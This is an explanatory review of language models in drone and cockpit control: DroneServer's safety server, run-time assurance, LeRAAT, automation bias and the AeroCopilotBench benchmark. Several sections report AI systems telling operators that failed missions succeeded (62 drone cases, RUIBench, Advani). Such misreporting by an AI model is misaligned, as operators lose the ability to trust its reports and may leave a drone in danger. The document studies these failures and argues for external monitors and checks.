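AESOP's language model chooses from a few plans that other software keeps feasible. DroneServer gives its model more authority. The model can order a take-off, movement or landing at any point in the flight, but software between it and the drone refuses any command that breaks a fixed rule. Ramos Silva and Burke built the system at the University of California, Irvine, and describe it in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026). They assume the model's commands can't be trusted, so they rely on the surrounding software for safety.

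### Stabilising, sequencing and refusing

The operator describes a mission in ordinary language. The model carries it out by calling functions from a list of 98, such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A server checks each call, passes acceptable ones to the autopilot (ArduPilot or PX4) and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next call.

| Layer | What it does | How fast it works |
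|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, on the drone | Keeps the drone stable and runs the failsafes | Hundreds of times a second |
| Language model, on the ground or in the cloud | Interprets the request and puts the commands in order | 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per step (median, depending on the model) |
| Server, on the ground | Accepts or refuses each command | About 0.12 milliseconds per check |

The server limits the drone's height, speed and destination, and has its own geofence, separate from any in the autopilot. It checks that the drone's position data are recent. If the data are old, it refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts commands that recover the drone. An emergency command to land or return to the launch point never needs confirmation.

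### Routine missions

Ramos Silva and Burke tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting one twice because they tested it with its reasoning mode on and off. The six routine missions were to take off, hold for about ten seconds and land; fly 60 metres north; fly a square; upload and fly a plan; fly out and return; and read and change a setting. Each model attempted each mission five times on each simulated autopilot. They used flight records to decide whether each attempt passed.

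| Models that passed at least 90% of routine missions | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the length of the hold | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Counting the length of the hold | 1 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The drop is so steep partly because of the 90% threshold. Six missions flown five times each make 30 trials, so a model needs 27 passes. A model that fails four of its five holds can pass at most 26.

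The pass rates are also somewhat inflated. After fixing faults in the server, Ramos Silva and Burke repeated failed trials but kept every pass, which could only raise the scores. However, 13 of the PX4 failures came from a server fault, in which the server accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started when it had not.

A fixed script with no language model passed every routine mission it flew on ArduPilot and, once the server's faults were fixed, on PX4. It was faster than the models and its timing was exact. The models were more useful when the request left some details unspecified. In a separate mission, they had to use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. Of the study's missions, this was the most like a diversion, but the drone was working normally and the prompt specified the kind of place to look for.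 None of the missions simulated a failing motor or battery.

The models also flew two small real drones, passing 25 of 27 scored trials. They flew inside netted cages, with a three-metre ceiling and a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors.

### Ten seconds without a clock

In all 110 trials of the hold mission, the drone reached the right height and landed, but only 26 holds were within two seconds of the requested 10 seconds. Another 53 were too short, and 31 were too long. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds.

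The models had no timer. They could let time pass only by making another call, such as asking for the drone's status, so

length of hold ≈ number of calls × time per call

A model that takes 3.1 seconds per call will hold for about nine seconds if it checks the status three times, while one that takes 0.6 seconds would need about 17 checks. Neither model has access to its own call times, which vary from call to call.

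Emergency procedures often depend on short waits, such as Autoland's 25 seconds of level flight or the pause before most PX4 failsafes. If a drone had to hold for ten seconds while people left the landing spot, a model that ended the hold after six seconds would send the drone down while people were still there.

Ramos Silva and Burke propose adding the time to every status report and giving the model a function that waits for a set period. A clock alone may not be enough. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer models with access to a clock to work on computer tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest request for each task. Working for a stated time is harder than calling a wait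 function, so the problem is probably smaller for a simple hold than these figures suggest. They are more relevant to an instruction such as "search for a better field, but land within two minutes".

Models are also poor at predicting how long their own work will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that GPT-5 was right about only 2 of 11 pairs of tasks whose complexity labels were misleading. Garikaparthi advises developers to track time and enforce timeouts outside the model. On a drone with two minutes of power left, ordinary code should therefore count down and start the landing, even if the model is still searching.

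The same division helps if the link fails, because DroneServer can take over a whole flight plan and monitor it to the end. In one test, a script started a survey this way, and the drone completed the 37.8-minute flight even though the script was absent for four minutes. When models supervised a different long mission, only three of nine trials passed.

### Failed flights reported as successes

Across all the missions, 124 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In 62 of those failures, the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded.

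Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In five, the model repeated a false status from the server, and in another 23 it misread a true one. Most often, the server had returned "success" when it accepted a movement command, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim. One model reported its mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

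A report of success was still usually correct, because most flights succeeded. If the models reported all 913 successful flights as successes, about 94% of their success reports were correct. These reports would be less reliable in emergencies, where failure is more likely. If half of all flights failed and the models still reported half of the failures as successes, one success report in three would be false. An operator who trusted a false report might turn to another drone while the first was still in trouble.

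The problem extends beyond drones and older models. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent systems that controlled robot arms in simulation. When they failed a task, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 still claimed to have completed it 82% of the time, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so 71% of the time. The failures were often visible, since a fresh model that saw only the final camera images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims as false and 81% of Codex's. The systems made most of their false claims without checking the scene one last time.

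Checking each action separately helped only a little. When Bai and colleagues told Claude Code whether each grasp or placement had worked, it made false claims in 81% of failures, down from 88%, and its success rate did not change. A robot can complete every step and still fail the task, and a drone can likewise carry out every command and still land in the wrong field.

An independent check of the result may work better. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Models falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Only the telecom setting had this check, so other differences between the settings may explain part of the gap. A second language model that reads the transcript is a poor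 substitute. Advani found that models used this way told false successes from real ones only slightly better than chance, largely because confident wording misled them.

Part of this check is easy for drones. The autopilot estimates the drone's position, so ordinary code can compare it with the target and report whether the drone has arrived. Similarly, code can check that the drone has landed and its motors have stopped, but checking that it landed somewhere sensible is harder.

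### The geofence trials

Another mission was to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62, they issued the command and the server blocked it, so the drone stayed in its permitted zone. The models' caution alone was not enough, since drones left the zone in 9 of 30 trials with an older server that had no geofence.

The 62 blocked commands alone cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%. But the geofence is ordinary code, so engineers can test it as thoroughly as Autoland's airport ranking, without running a language model. That testing is still necessary, because Ramos Silva and Burke found and fixed several faults in their own safety checks, including one in the height limit that could have hidden a geofence breach. The server also cannot block commands that reach the drone from another control program.

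Asking the model itself for confirmation did not stop it when it had been manipulated, so a safeguard should not depend on the model's agreement.

### Run-time assurance and ASTM F3269

DroneServer follows the run-time assurance pattern, in which the server monitors the model and limits it. The standards organisation ASTM International sets out this pattern for aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

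| Part in F3269 | Purpose | Equivalent in DroneServer |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task without having passed the usual aviation checks | The language model |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that would make the aircraft unsafe | The server's limits and geofence |
| Switch | Decides which function controls the aircraft | The server passes on or refuses each command |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe when the complex function misbehaves | Mostly missing, although the autopilot has its own failsafes |

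One of the standard's examples treats a human pilot as the complex function. Software monitors the aircraft's path and takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. US Air Force F-16s carry such a system.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the true limit. For a drone approaching a geofence, the margin must be at least

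margin = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of two seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the drone needs 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 metres to stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it needs 13.5 metres. A language model has no guaranteed reaction time, so no margin would be certain to be enough if the monitor had to wait for its answer. If the margin is too large, the monitor will keep interrupting safe flights, so ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms as well.

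Detecting danger is only half of the task. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind the standard's revision. Wherever the complex function operates, the aircraft needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe:

protected conditions = conditions a monitor covers ∩ conditions a recovery function covers

Designers must fill any gap or forbid the aircraft from operating there. The monitor and recovery function must also meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed.

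Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that DroneServer falls short on both counts. It is a research prototype that has not gone through aviation's assurance process, and it mostly refuses bad commands instead of handing control to a recovery function.

### When refusing a command is unsafe

Refusing a command works well if the drone can safely continue what it was doing. In a test on a real drone, a script told the drone to fly to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The server refused the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. In simulation, the server's refusals included the rule the model had broken and what to do instead, and models still passed 22 of the 27 routine trials in which a command was refused.

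Suppose a drone with a failing battery has 30 seconds of power left above a crowded car park, and the nearest clear field is 40 metres outside the fence. If the model orders the drone to the field, the server will reject the command, and the drone will hover above the crowd while the model generates another. The server will allow an immediate landing because the car park is inside the fence.

Under eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*, part of the online US federal regulations, a human drone pilot who must act immediately in an emergency may deviate from the drone rules as far as the emergency requires. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives pilots of crewed aircraft the same power. The FAA at first proposed to withhold it from drone pilots but granted it in the final rule. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency* reprints the agency's original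 reasoning, which was that a small drone is so easy to land that its pilot should never need to break a rule.

Giving the same power to a language model would defeat the purpose of the geofence, because a mistaken or manipulated model could declare an emergency whenever the fence blocked its route. A safer design would let the battery monitor, but not the model, open a route to emergency fields that a person had approved before the flight. A conventional recovery function could then fly the route. If nobody has approved a field, ending the flight may be the least harmful option. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight when it crosses its geofence, so that it cannot continue over a populated area. This approach suits an aircraft that flies over empty land, but it would be dangerous above a city.

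Even a perfect geofence would not help the model choose well inside it. Suppose the fence encloses a field full of cattle, a field crossed by a power line, and a clear field. The server would accept an order to land in any of them. A designer could add rules for cattle and power lines, but that would mean listing hazards in advance, which language models were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Checking whether a decision is reasonable

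*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further check, called a cognition envelope, for decisions that are physically safe but wrong. This separate software compares a model's decision with outside evidence, then accepts it, rejects it or refers it to a person.

They built one for drones searching for a missing person. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a broken pair of glasses, GPT-4o describes it, judges whether it is relevant and proposes areas to search next. The envelope checks each proposal against a map of where the person is likely to be. For each small square of the map, it calculates

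likelihood = reachability × attraction

Reachability depends on how far the person could have walked since the last sighting, given the terrain. Attraction reflects how strongly lost people tend to follow features such as trails and shorelines. The software averages the likelihood over each search area and compares the proposal with the best area:

ratio = score of proposed area / score of best area

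The envelope accepts a proposal only if both this ratio and the area's rank are high enough. If only one of them meets a lower standard, the envelope alerts an operator, and if neither does, it rejects the proposal. The standards loosen when the map is uncertain. A second check is meant to stop searches that would take too much time or battery.

The team wrote ten search scenarios, half of them based on real incidents, and varied the clue, the conditions and the time since the last sighting to make 350 tests. GPT-4o judged the relevance of 57 of 60 clues correctly. The envelope then assessed the search plans that followed from the relevant clues:

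| Where the clue was | Accepted | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably inside the current search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Further away | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures show that the envelope treats likely and unlikely places differently, but not whether it catches mistakes, because the team did not establish which plans were good. Some rejected plans may have been the right response to a surprising but real clue.

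The team therefore also tested a version that updates the map when GPT-4o judges a clue relevant. This version accepted more plans, both near and far, but its envelope is less independent of the model it checks. If GPT-4o mistook a stranger's hat for the missing person's, the map would shift towards the hat and the envelope would be more likely to approve a search there. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recognise the risk of shared evidence, but this error did not arise in their tests, where GPT-4o correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant clues.

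An envelope for emergency landings could use the land-use maps from the ELSS framework and the drone's remaining range to reject a playground at noon or a field too far to reach. If such software could rank every field reliably, the drone could fly to the best one without a language model. An envelope is most useful when it can rule out some bad choices but lacks information that the model has. For example, the map may show open farmland while the model detects cattle in the camera image.

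Speed would also be a problem. GPT-4o's part of the search system took 12 seconds per clue on average. The envelope then took about three seconds for one square kilometre and a minute for 66 square kilometres. As with the ELSS framework, software could prepare most of a landing map before take-off. Referring doubtful choices to a person would still take time, and would be impossible for a drone that has lost its link.

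## Advising airline pilots in a simulator: LeRAAT

A language model can also advise the crew without controlling the aircraft. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assistant, built at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320neo. Because LeRAAT cannot command the aircraft, it has nothing like DroneServer's geofence, and the pilot is the only safeguard against a bad answer.

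### From a warning to written advice

LeRAAT runs alongside X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. It stays silent until the aircraft raises a master warning or master caution (general alarms that direct the crew to their displays) or the pilot asks for help. It then works in four steps:

1. A plug-in collects the flight data and the messages from the A320's own monitoring system, which identify what has failed.
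2. A server finds the ten most relevant passages in the aircraft's manuals and other procedures, and looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports.
3. The server puts all of this into one prompt, and GPT-4o writes short advice.
4. The advice appears in a window in the cockpit, where the pilot can ask further questions.

LeRAAT uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Without RAG, the model would rely on what it learned in training, which may include little of an airline's private manuals. Before the flight, software cuts the manuals into short overlapping passages and calculates an embedding for each, a list of numbers like those AESOP uses to recognise unusual scenes. In flight, it calculates an embedding for the current problem and picks the ten passages whose embeddings are closest. Engineers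 can adapt the system to another aircraft type by swapping the manuals, without retraining the model.

### What retrieval does not prevent

RAG makes invented procedures less likely, but the search can return the wrong passage. The procedures for two different hydraulic failures may share most of their words, so their embeddings may be almost equally close to the query. The answer may also depend on several passages, such as a checklist, a list of lost systems and a table of landing distances. If the search finds each of three passages 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all three only

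0.95³ ≈ 86%

of the time. Schlichting and colleagues do not report how often LeRAAT retrieved the right passages.

The model can misread the right passage or fall back on general knowledge, even when the passage is in its prompt. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of how accurately models carry out emergency procedures, found errors where general knowledge conflicted with the requirements of a particular aircraft.

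LeRAAT's search also could not retrieve the notices to pilots that announce closed runways and broken equipment, because the system did not receive them. It could therefore quote the manual perfectly and still recommend an airport whose only long runway had closed that morning. Early versions of Autoland lacked these notices too.

### Two emergencies and three pilots

Schlichting and colleagues asked three professional pilots to fly two scenarios. In the first, the aircraft is cruising from Miami to San Francisco at about 32,000 feet when the pilot notices that one wing tank holds much less fuel than the other. The pilot activates LeRAAT, which identifies a possible fuel leak and ranks diversion airports by runway length, weather and distance.

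In the second, two hydraulic pumps fail on final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the master warning activates LeRAAT automatically. LeRAAT advises the pilot to land despite weakened brakes and flight controls, because more systems could fail if the flight continued.

All three pilots valued the comparison of nearby airports most. One, who flies the A320, said other systems lack this summary of where the aircraft can go and why. All three wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. The pilots also asked for notices and more information about runway directions.

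Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, especially on the approach to Seattle. This is very weak evidence that the advice helped. Splitting three pilots into those who followed it and those who did not leaves only one pilot in one of the groups. A pilot who accepts the first suggestion will also tend to finish sooner than one who considers alternatives, even if the suggestion is bad. The team did not report whether each decision was correct, or compare the pilots with others who had no assistant. They caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success.

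### Further tests with pilots

Schlichting and colleagues expected LLMs to be most useful in general aviation, where pilots usually have less training than airline crews. They announced a larger study there, but it does not appear to have been published. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that the Stanford group has since tested an iPad-based retrieval assistant in a real aircraft. Twenty-four pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without the assistant. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026. The comparison should be far more informative than three pilots' comments, although test pilots are unusually well prepared to question a new system.

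A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows how retrieval can fail. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 pilots to fly a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine light aeroplane, from a mountain airport on a very hot day. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, which could retrieve information from the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos and airport documents. The other group had LISA, a program that compares the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

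| Task | With Claude | With LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a weak engine and reject the take-off | 0% | 80% |
| Take off with a healthy engine and clear the mountains | 36% | 100% |

After the first task, nine of the eleven pilots in the Claude group stopped using it. The other two asked about flaps before the second take-off, received a wrong answer, and crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered, but the G36's handbook called for them to be up in these conditions. Arnold and colleagues do not report whether the search missed the relevant page or Claude failed to use it.

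Claude's answer is stronger evidence than the crash numbers that it made matters worse. The answer confirmed a mistaken belief that many pilots already held, and it reduced the aircraft's performance. The crash numbers alone do not show harm, because both pilots who used Claude crashed but so did five of the nine who did not. If seven of the eleven were going to crash anyway, there would be a 38% chance that both Claude users were among them.

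The comparison with LISA also does not isolate the effect of using a language model. LISA gave warnings unprompted, while Claude only answered questions, and the tasks recreated the kind of accident that LISA's warnings were drawn from. But the first task exposes a weakness that LeRAAT may share. The only sign of the weak engine was a gauge showing about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and an assistant that waits for an alarm or a question would not mention it.

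Other recent studies of pilots did not involve emergencies. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), eight licensed pilots completed preflight tasks faster in virtual reality when a language model adjusted cues to their measured mental workload. *Hand by Hand* (2025) used a model to help trainees learn cockpit operations and accepted delays of several seconds only because the tasks were not time-critical.

More than a dozen companies are working on AI for cockpits, according to *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026). Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists pilot assistance among the first intended uses.

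### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in 80 students using a simple flight simulation. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

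| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six it failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. They did so even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's reliability.

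Yet the group with the aid did better overall. Each event the aid handled correctly raised the average score by about 0.13, and each one it got wrong lowered the score by about 0.52. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop being useful once it mishandled about 20% of events. This estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, but landing on a closed runway is much worse than missing a gauge. Nobody has measured the equivalent error rate for LeRAAT.

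Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to modern electronic cockpits. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, so asking pilots afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they checked the automation.

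A second pilot may not solve the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss unannounced events. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

These experiments used simple alerts, whereas a language model gives reasons. Those reasons could help a pilot spot a mistake, but they could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Pilots may also trust an assistant too little, as most of the Claude group in Arnold and colleagues' study eventually did.

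### When the pilot has no time to check

Schlichting and colleagues list human review among their protections against wrong advice, with pilots and other experts as "the final authority". This works only if the pilot has time to review the advice:

time needed = model's response + reading + checking + acting

In the fuel scenario, there is time. The pilot can test the model's diagnosis with figures from the cockpit:

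missing fuel = fuel at departure − fuel burned − fuel remaining

A result well above zero suggests a leak, while one near zero suggests that the engines have drawn unevenly from the tanks. The pilot can then compare the suggested airports with the weather reports and ask controllers about closed runways.

The crew has less time on the approach to Seattle. An airliner descending at the usual three degrees and 140 knots loses about 740 feet a minute, so a warning at 2,000 feet leaves about 160 seconds before touchdown. If GPT-4o takes 10 seconds to answer, the pilot takes 15 seconds to read the advice, and the crew needs 90 seconds to check the landing distance with weakened brakes, only 45 seconds remain to act. One pilot has to fly the damaged aircraft throughout. These times are assumptions, because Schlichting and colleagues do not report how long LeRAAT took.

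The crew could climb away to gain time to check LeRAAT's advice, but the advice was to avoid prolonging the flight, so they would have to reject it in order to check it. If they cannot check it, their authority only lets them choose between trusting the model and ignoring it. Trusting it makes sense if it is right more often than the crew would be under the same pressure, but only tests with known correct answers could establish that. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that overreliance on AI has already harmed users and bystanders, so giving a person the final decision is not enough.

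### Recommending an airport or helping the pilot compare

LeRAAT presents a ranked list only after an emergency begins. An assistant could instead help pilots compare airports throughout the flight and leave the choice to them. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested both approaches with 32 professional pilots in a simulated A320. Their aid used a conventional weighted score instead of a language model. Each pilot used one of four versions of the aid in three scenarios.

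In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not consider that many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency begins | Chose Hanover |
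|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Airport data | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Airport data with problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Airport data with problems highlighted | Up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

The pilots knew that the aid took into account only the information shown in its table, and the researchers had encouraged them to think beyond it. The difference between one and six pilots is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02). The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker, because even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as that between six and four would favour continuous support about 30% of the time.

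Highlights can also mislead pilots. The aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots turned towards Hanover even though they considered Berlin's runways acceptable.

Recommendations did not reliably save time either. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, and pilots who also had continuous support decided about 99 seconds sooner. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, neither group was significantly faster than pilots with the plain table. Pilots with both kinds of support were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence is weak (*p* = 0.07). Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for urgent emergencies during normal flight, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without such a plan had to check the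 recommendation from scratch.

LeRAAT could adopt this combination by showing its airport data before any alarm, though it would still need data on traffic and closures. It is unclear how much of the work requires a language model. Thirty of Zhang and colleagues' 32 pilots valued having the information in one place, which even the plain table provided, and LeRAAT's three pilots praised much the same thing. Autoland already ranks airports in under a second using fixed weights. A language model is more useful for answering unexpected questions about the manuals.

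### Predicting which airport pilots would choose

In *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) tried to learn from pilots how to rank airports for an emergency landing. Their work contributes to an advisory system under development at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. In an earlier survey, 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios, using seven factors such as crosswind, fuel remaining and spare runway length.

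The team compared a neural network with two systems that learn "if–then" rules. In the simpler system, a rule applies when every factor *x*ᵢ lies between a lower and an upper limit:

*l*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ

A pilot could read such a rule as "if the crosswind is below this and the spare runway is above that, choose the second airport". The other system uses rules of the form

(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *A*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) ≤ 1

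which describes a tilted ellipsoid around a typical case *μ*. These rules can capture trade-offs between factors, such as accepting more crosswind when the runway is longer, but a pilot could not easily read one in an emergency.

| Method | Accuracy | Can a pilot read the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid rules | 86.3% | With difficulty |
| Neural network | 82.2% | No |
| Rules with simple limits | 78.3% | Yes |

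These figures overstate how well the methods would predict a real crew's choice. Twelve scenarios are too few to train on, so the team recombined the airports into 7,140 scenarios, the number of ways to choose three airports from 36. A formula rather than a pilot chose the preferred airport in each new scenario, based on its similarity to the originals. Because the team then split these scenarios randomly into training and test sets, every airport in the test set almost certainly also appeared in training.

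The scenarios also involved a fully working aircraft and gave no reason for the diversion. A pilot flying an aircraft with failed hydraulics might rank the same airports differently. A prediction counted as correct if it matched pilots' preferences, which may not be the safest choices.

Readable rules could still address a concern raised by the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study. Seventeen of them wanted to know exactly what the aid's evaluations took into account, while only three asked why it had recommended an airport. A pilot who reads a rule with seven named factors can see that traffic is not one of them.

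## Carrying out emergency checklists: AeroCopilotBench

LeRAAT only gave advice, and the pilots carried out every step. In *AeroCopilotBench*, a benchmark from Beihang University, the language model acts as pilot monitoring in a simulated light aircraft and operates the aircraft's systems during an emergency. Software then checks the model's actions against the aircraft's Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), the manufacturer's manual, which includes the emergency procedures.

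The Beihang team ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. It succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks.

### A cockpit of switches and rules

The tasks cover two aircraft. The Cessna 172S is a single-engine trainer with fixed landing gear. The Piper PA-44-180 Seminole has two engines, retractable gear, and propellers that can feather, or turn their blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. Each aircraft has six kinds of emergency, such as an engine fire or a failed alternator. The team varied details such as the starting switch positions and the affected engine to make 36 Cessna tasks and 37 Piper tasks.

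An imaginary captain flies the aircraft and decides where to land. The captain gives the model one instruction at the start and never speaks again. The model handles everything else, including the target speeds, through a simulated cockpit with three kinds of information:

- The model can read instruments and warnings but cannot change them.
- It can both read and set controls, such as switches and fuel selectors.
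- It can neither read nor set hidden facts, such as whether an engine is on fire. These change only when the controls meet the right conditions.

Because of the hidden facts, a model can extinguish a fire only by finding the right settings, not by declaring the fire out. It then has to check the instruments to see whether the settings worked.

The models had tools for looking up weather, airport notices, performance data and regulations, but none that returned an emergency checklist. The prompt contained an instruction to recall the handbook's procedures from memory and a warning that normal instrument readings do not prove that a procedure is complete.

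### An electrical fire from start to score

Ten of the tasks involve an electrical fire in the Cessna. The team compares a correct sequence with one run by DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Stage | Correct sequence | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Standby battery off, master switch off | Master switch off, standby battery left armed |
| Cut the airflow | Vents closed, cabin heat and air off | The same |
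| Fight the fire | Extinguisher used, avionics and other electrical loads off | The same |
| Check | Fire warning has gone out | Fire warning is still on |
| Clear the smoke | Vents open, cabin heat and air on | Vents open |
| Restore power | Master switch on, standby battery armed, avionics on | Master switch and avionics on |
| Finish | Run ends with the fire out | Run ends with the warning still on |

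According to Boldmethod, a flight-training website, the first two steps cut off the electricity feeding the fire. The master switch disconnects the main battery and the alternator, but the standby battery has its own switch. DeepSeek reasoned that the standby battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", so the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked the warnings five more times, and the fire warning was on each time.

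The score depends on three lists that the model is never shown. The terminal goals describe how the cockpit should be at the end. The critical goals are the terminal goals that represent the essential result of the procedure. The safety rules apply throughout the run.

goal score = 0 if any critical goal is unmet; otherwise, goals met / all goals

success = goal score of 1 and no safety rule broken

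The 73 tasks contain 259 safety rules. Most forbid an action under certain conditions, such as opening the vents while the fire is burning. Others forbid an action throughout the run, such as feathering the propeller of the working engine, or require an early action, such as setting the best glide speed soon after an engine failure. The model can work in any order that follows these rules.

DeepSeek broke the rules five times in its run. While the fire was burning, it opened the vents, switched on the battery and alternator halves of the master switch, and powered both avionics circuits.

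If it had then noticed the standby battery, switched it off, put out the fire and finished the procedure, every switch would have ended in the right position, for a goal score of 1, but the run would still have failed. In a real aircraft, the open vents would have fed air to the fire, and closing them later would not undo the damage. The simulator does not appear to make the fire grow, so the harm would show up only in the record of the broken rule, and a test of the final switch positions alone would miss it.

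The simulator carries out unsafe actions without reporting the rule violation to the model, so the model has to detect the mistake from the instrument readings, as a pilot would.

### Failures that cluster, and failures that come and go

| Model | Successful runs | All three runs right | Expected if every task were equally hard | Runs with no safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 38.3% | 97.3% |
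| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20.4% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 9.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 77.2% |
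| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% |

The fourth column is the success rate cubed. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs were independent and had the same chance of success on every task, it would get all three right on

0.726³ ≈ 38%

of tasks. The actual figure of 53.4% is higher, so the failures cluster in particular tasks.

Many tasks had mixed results, with both successes and failures. These failures are harder to manage than those on tasks that fail every time, which a single test would reveal. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs. It succeeded in all three runs on 39 tasks, which account for 117 of the successes. The other 42 successes came from the remaining 34 tasks, with at most two on each, so at least 21 tasks had mixed results. Across all the models, 31% of model-task combinations had mixed results.

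Models with similar success rates can also differ in consistency. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max succeeded almost equally often, but by the same calculation, Gemini had mixed results on at least 19 tasks and Qwen on at most 18.

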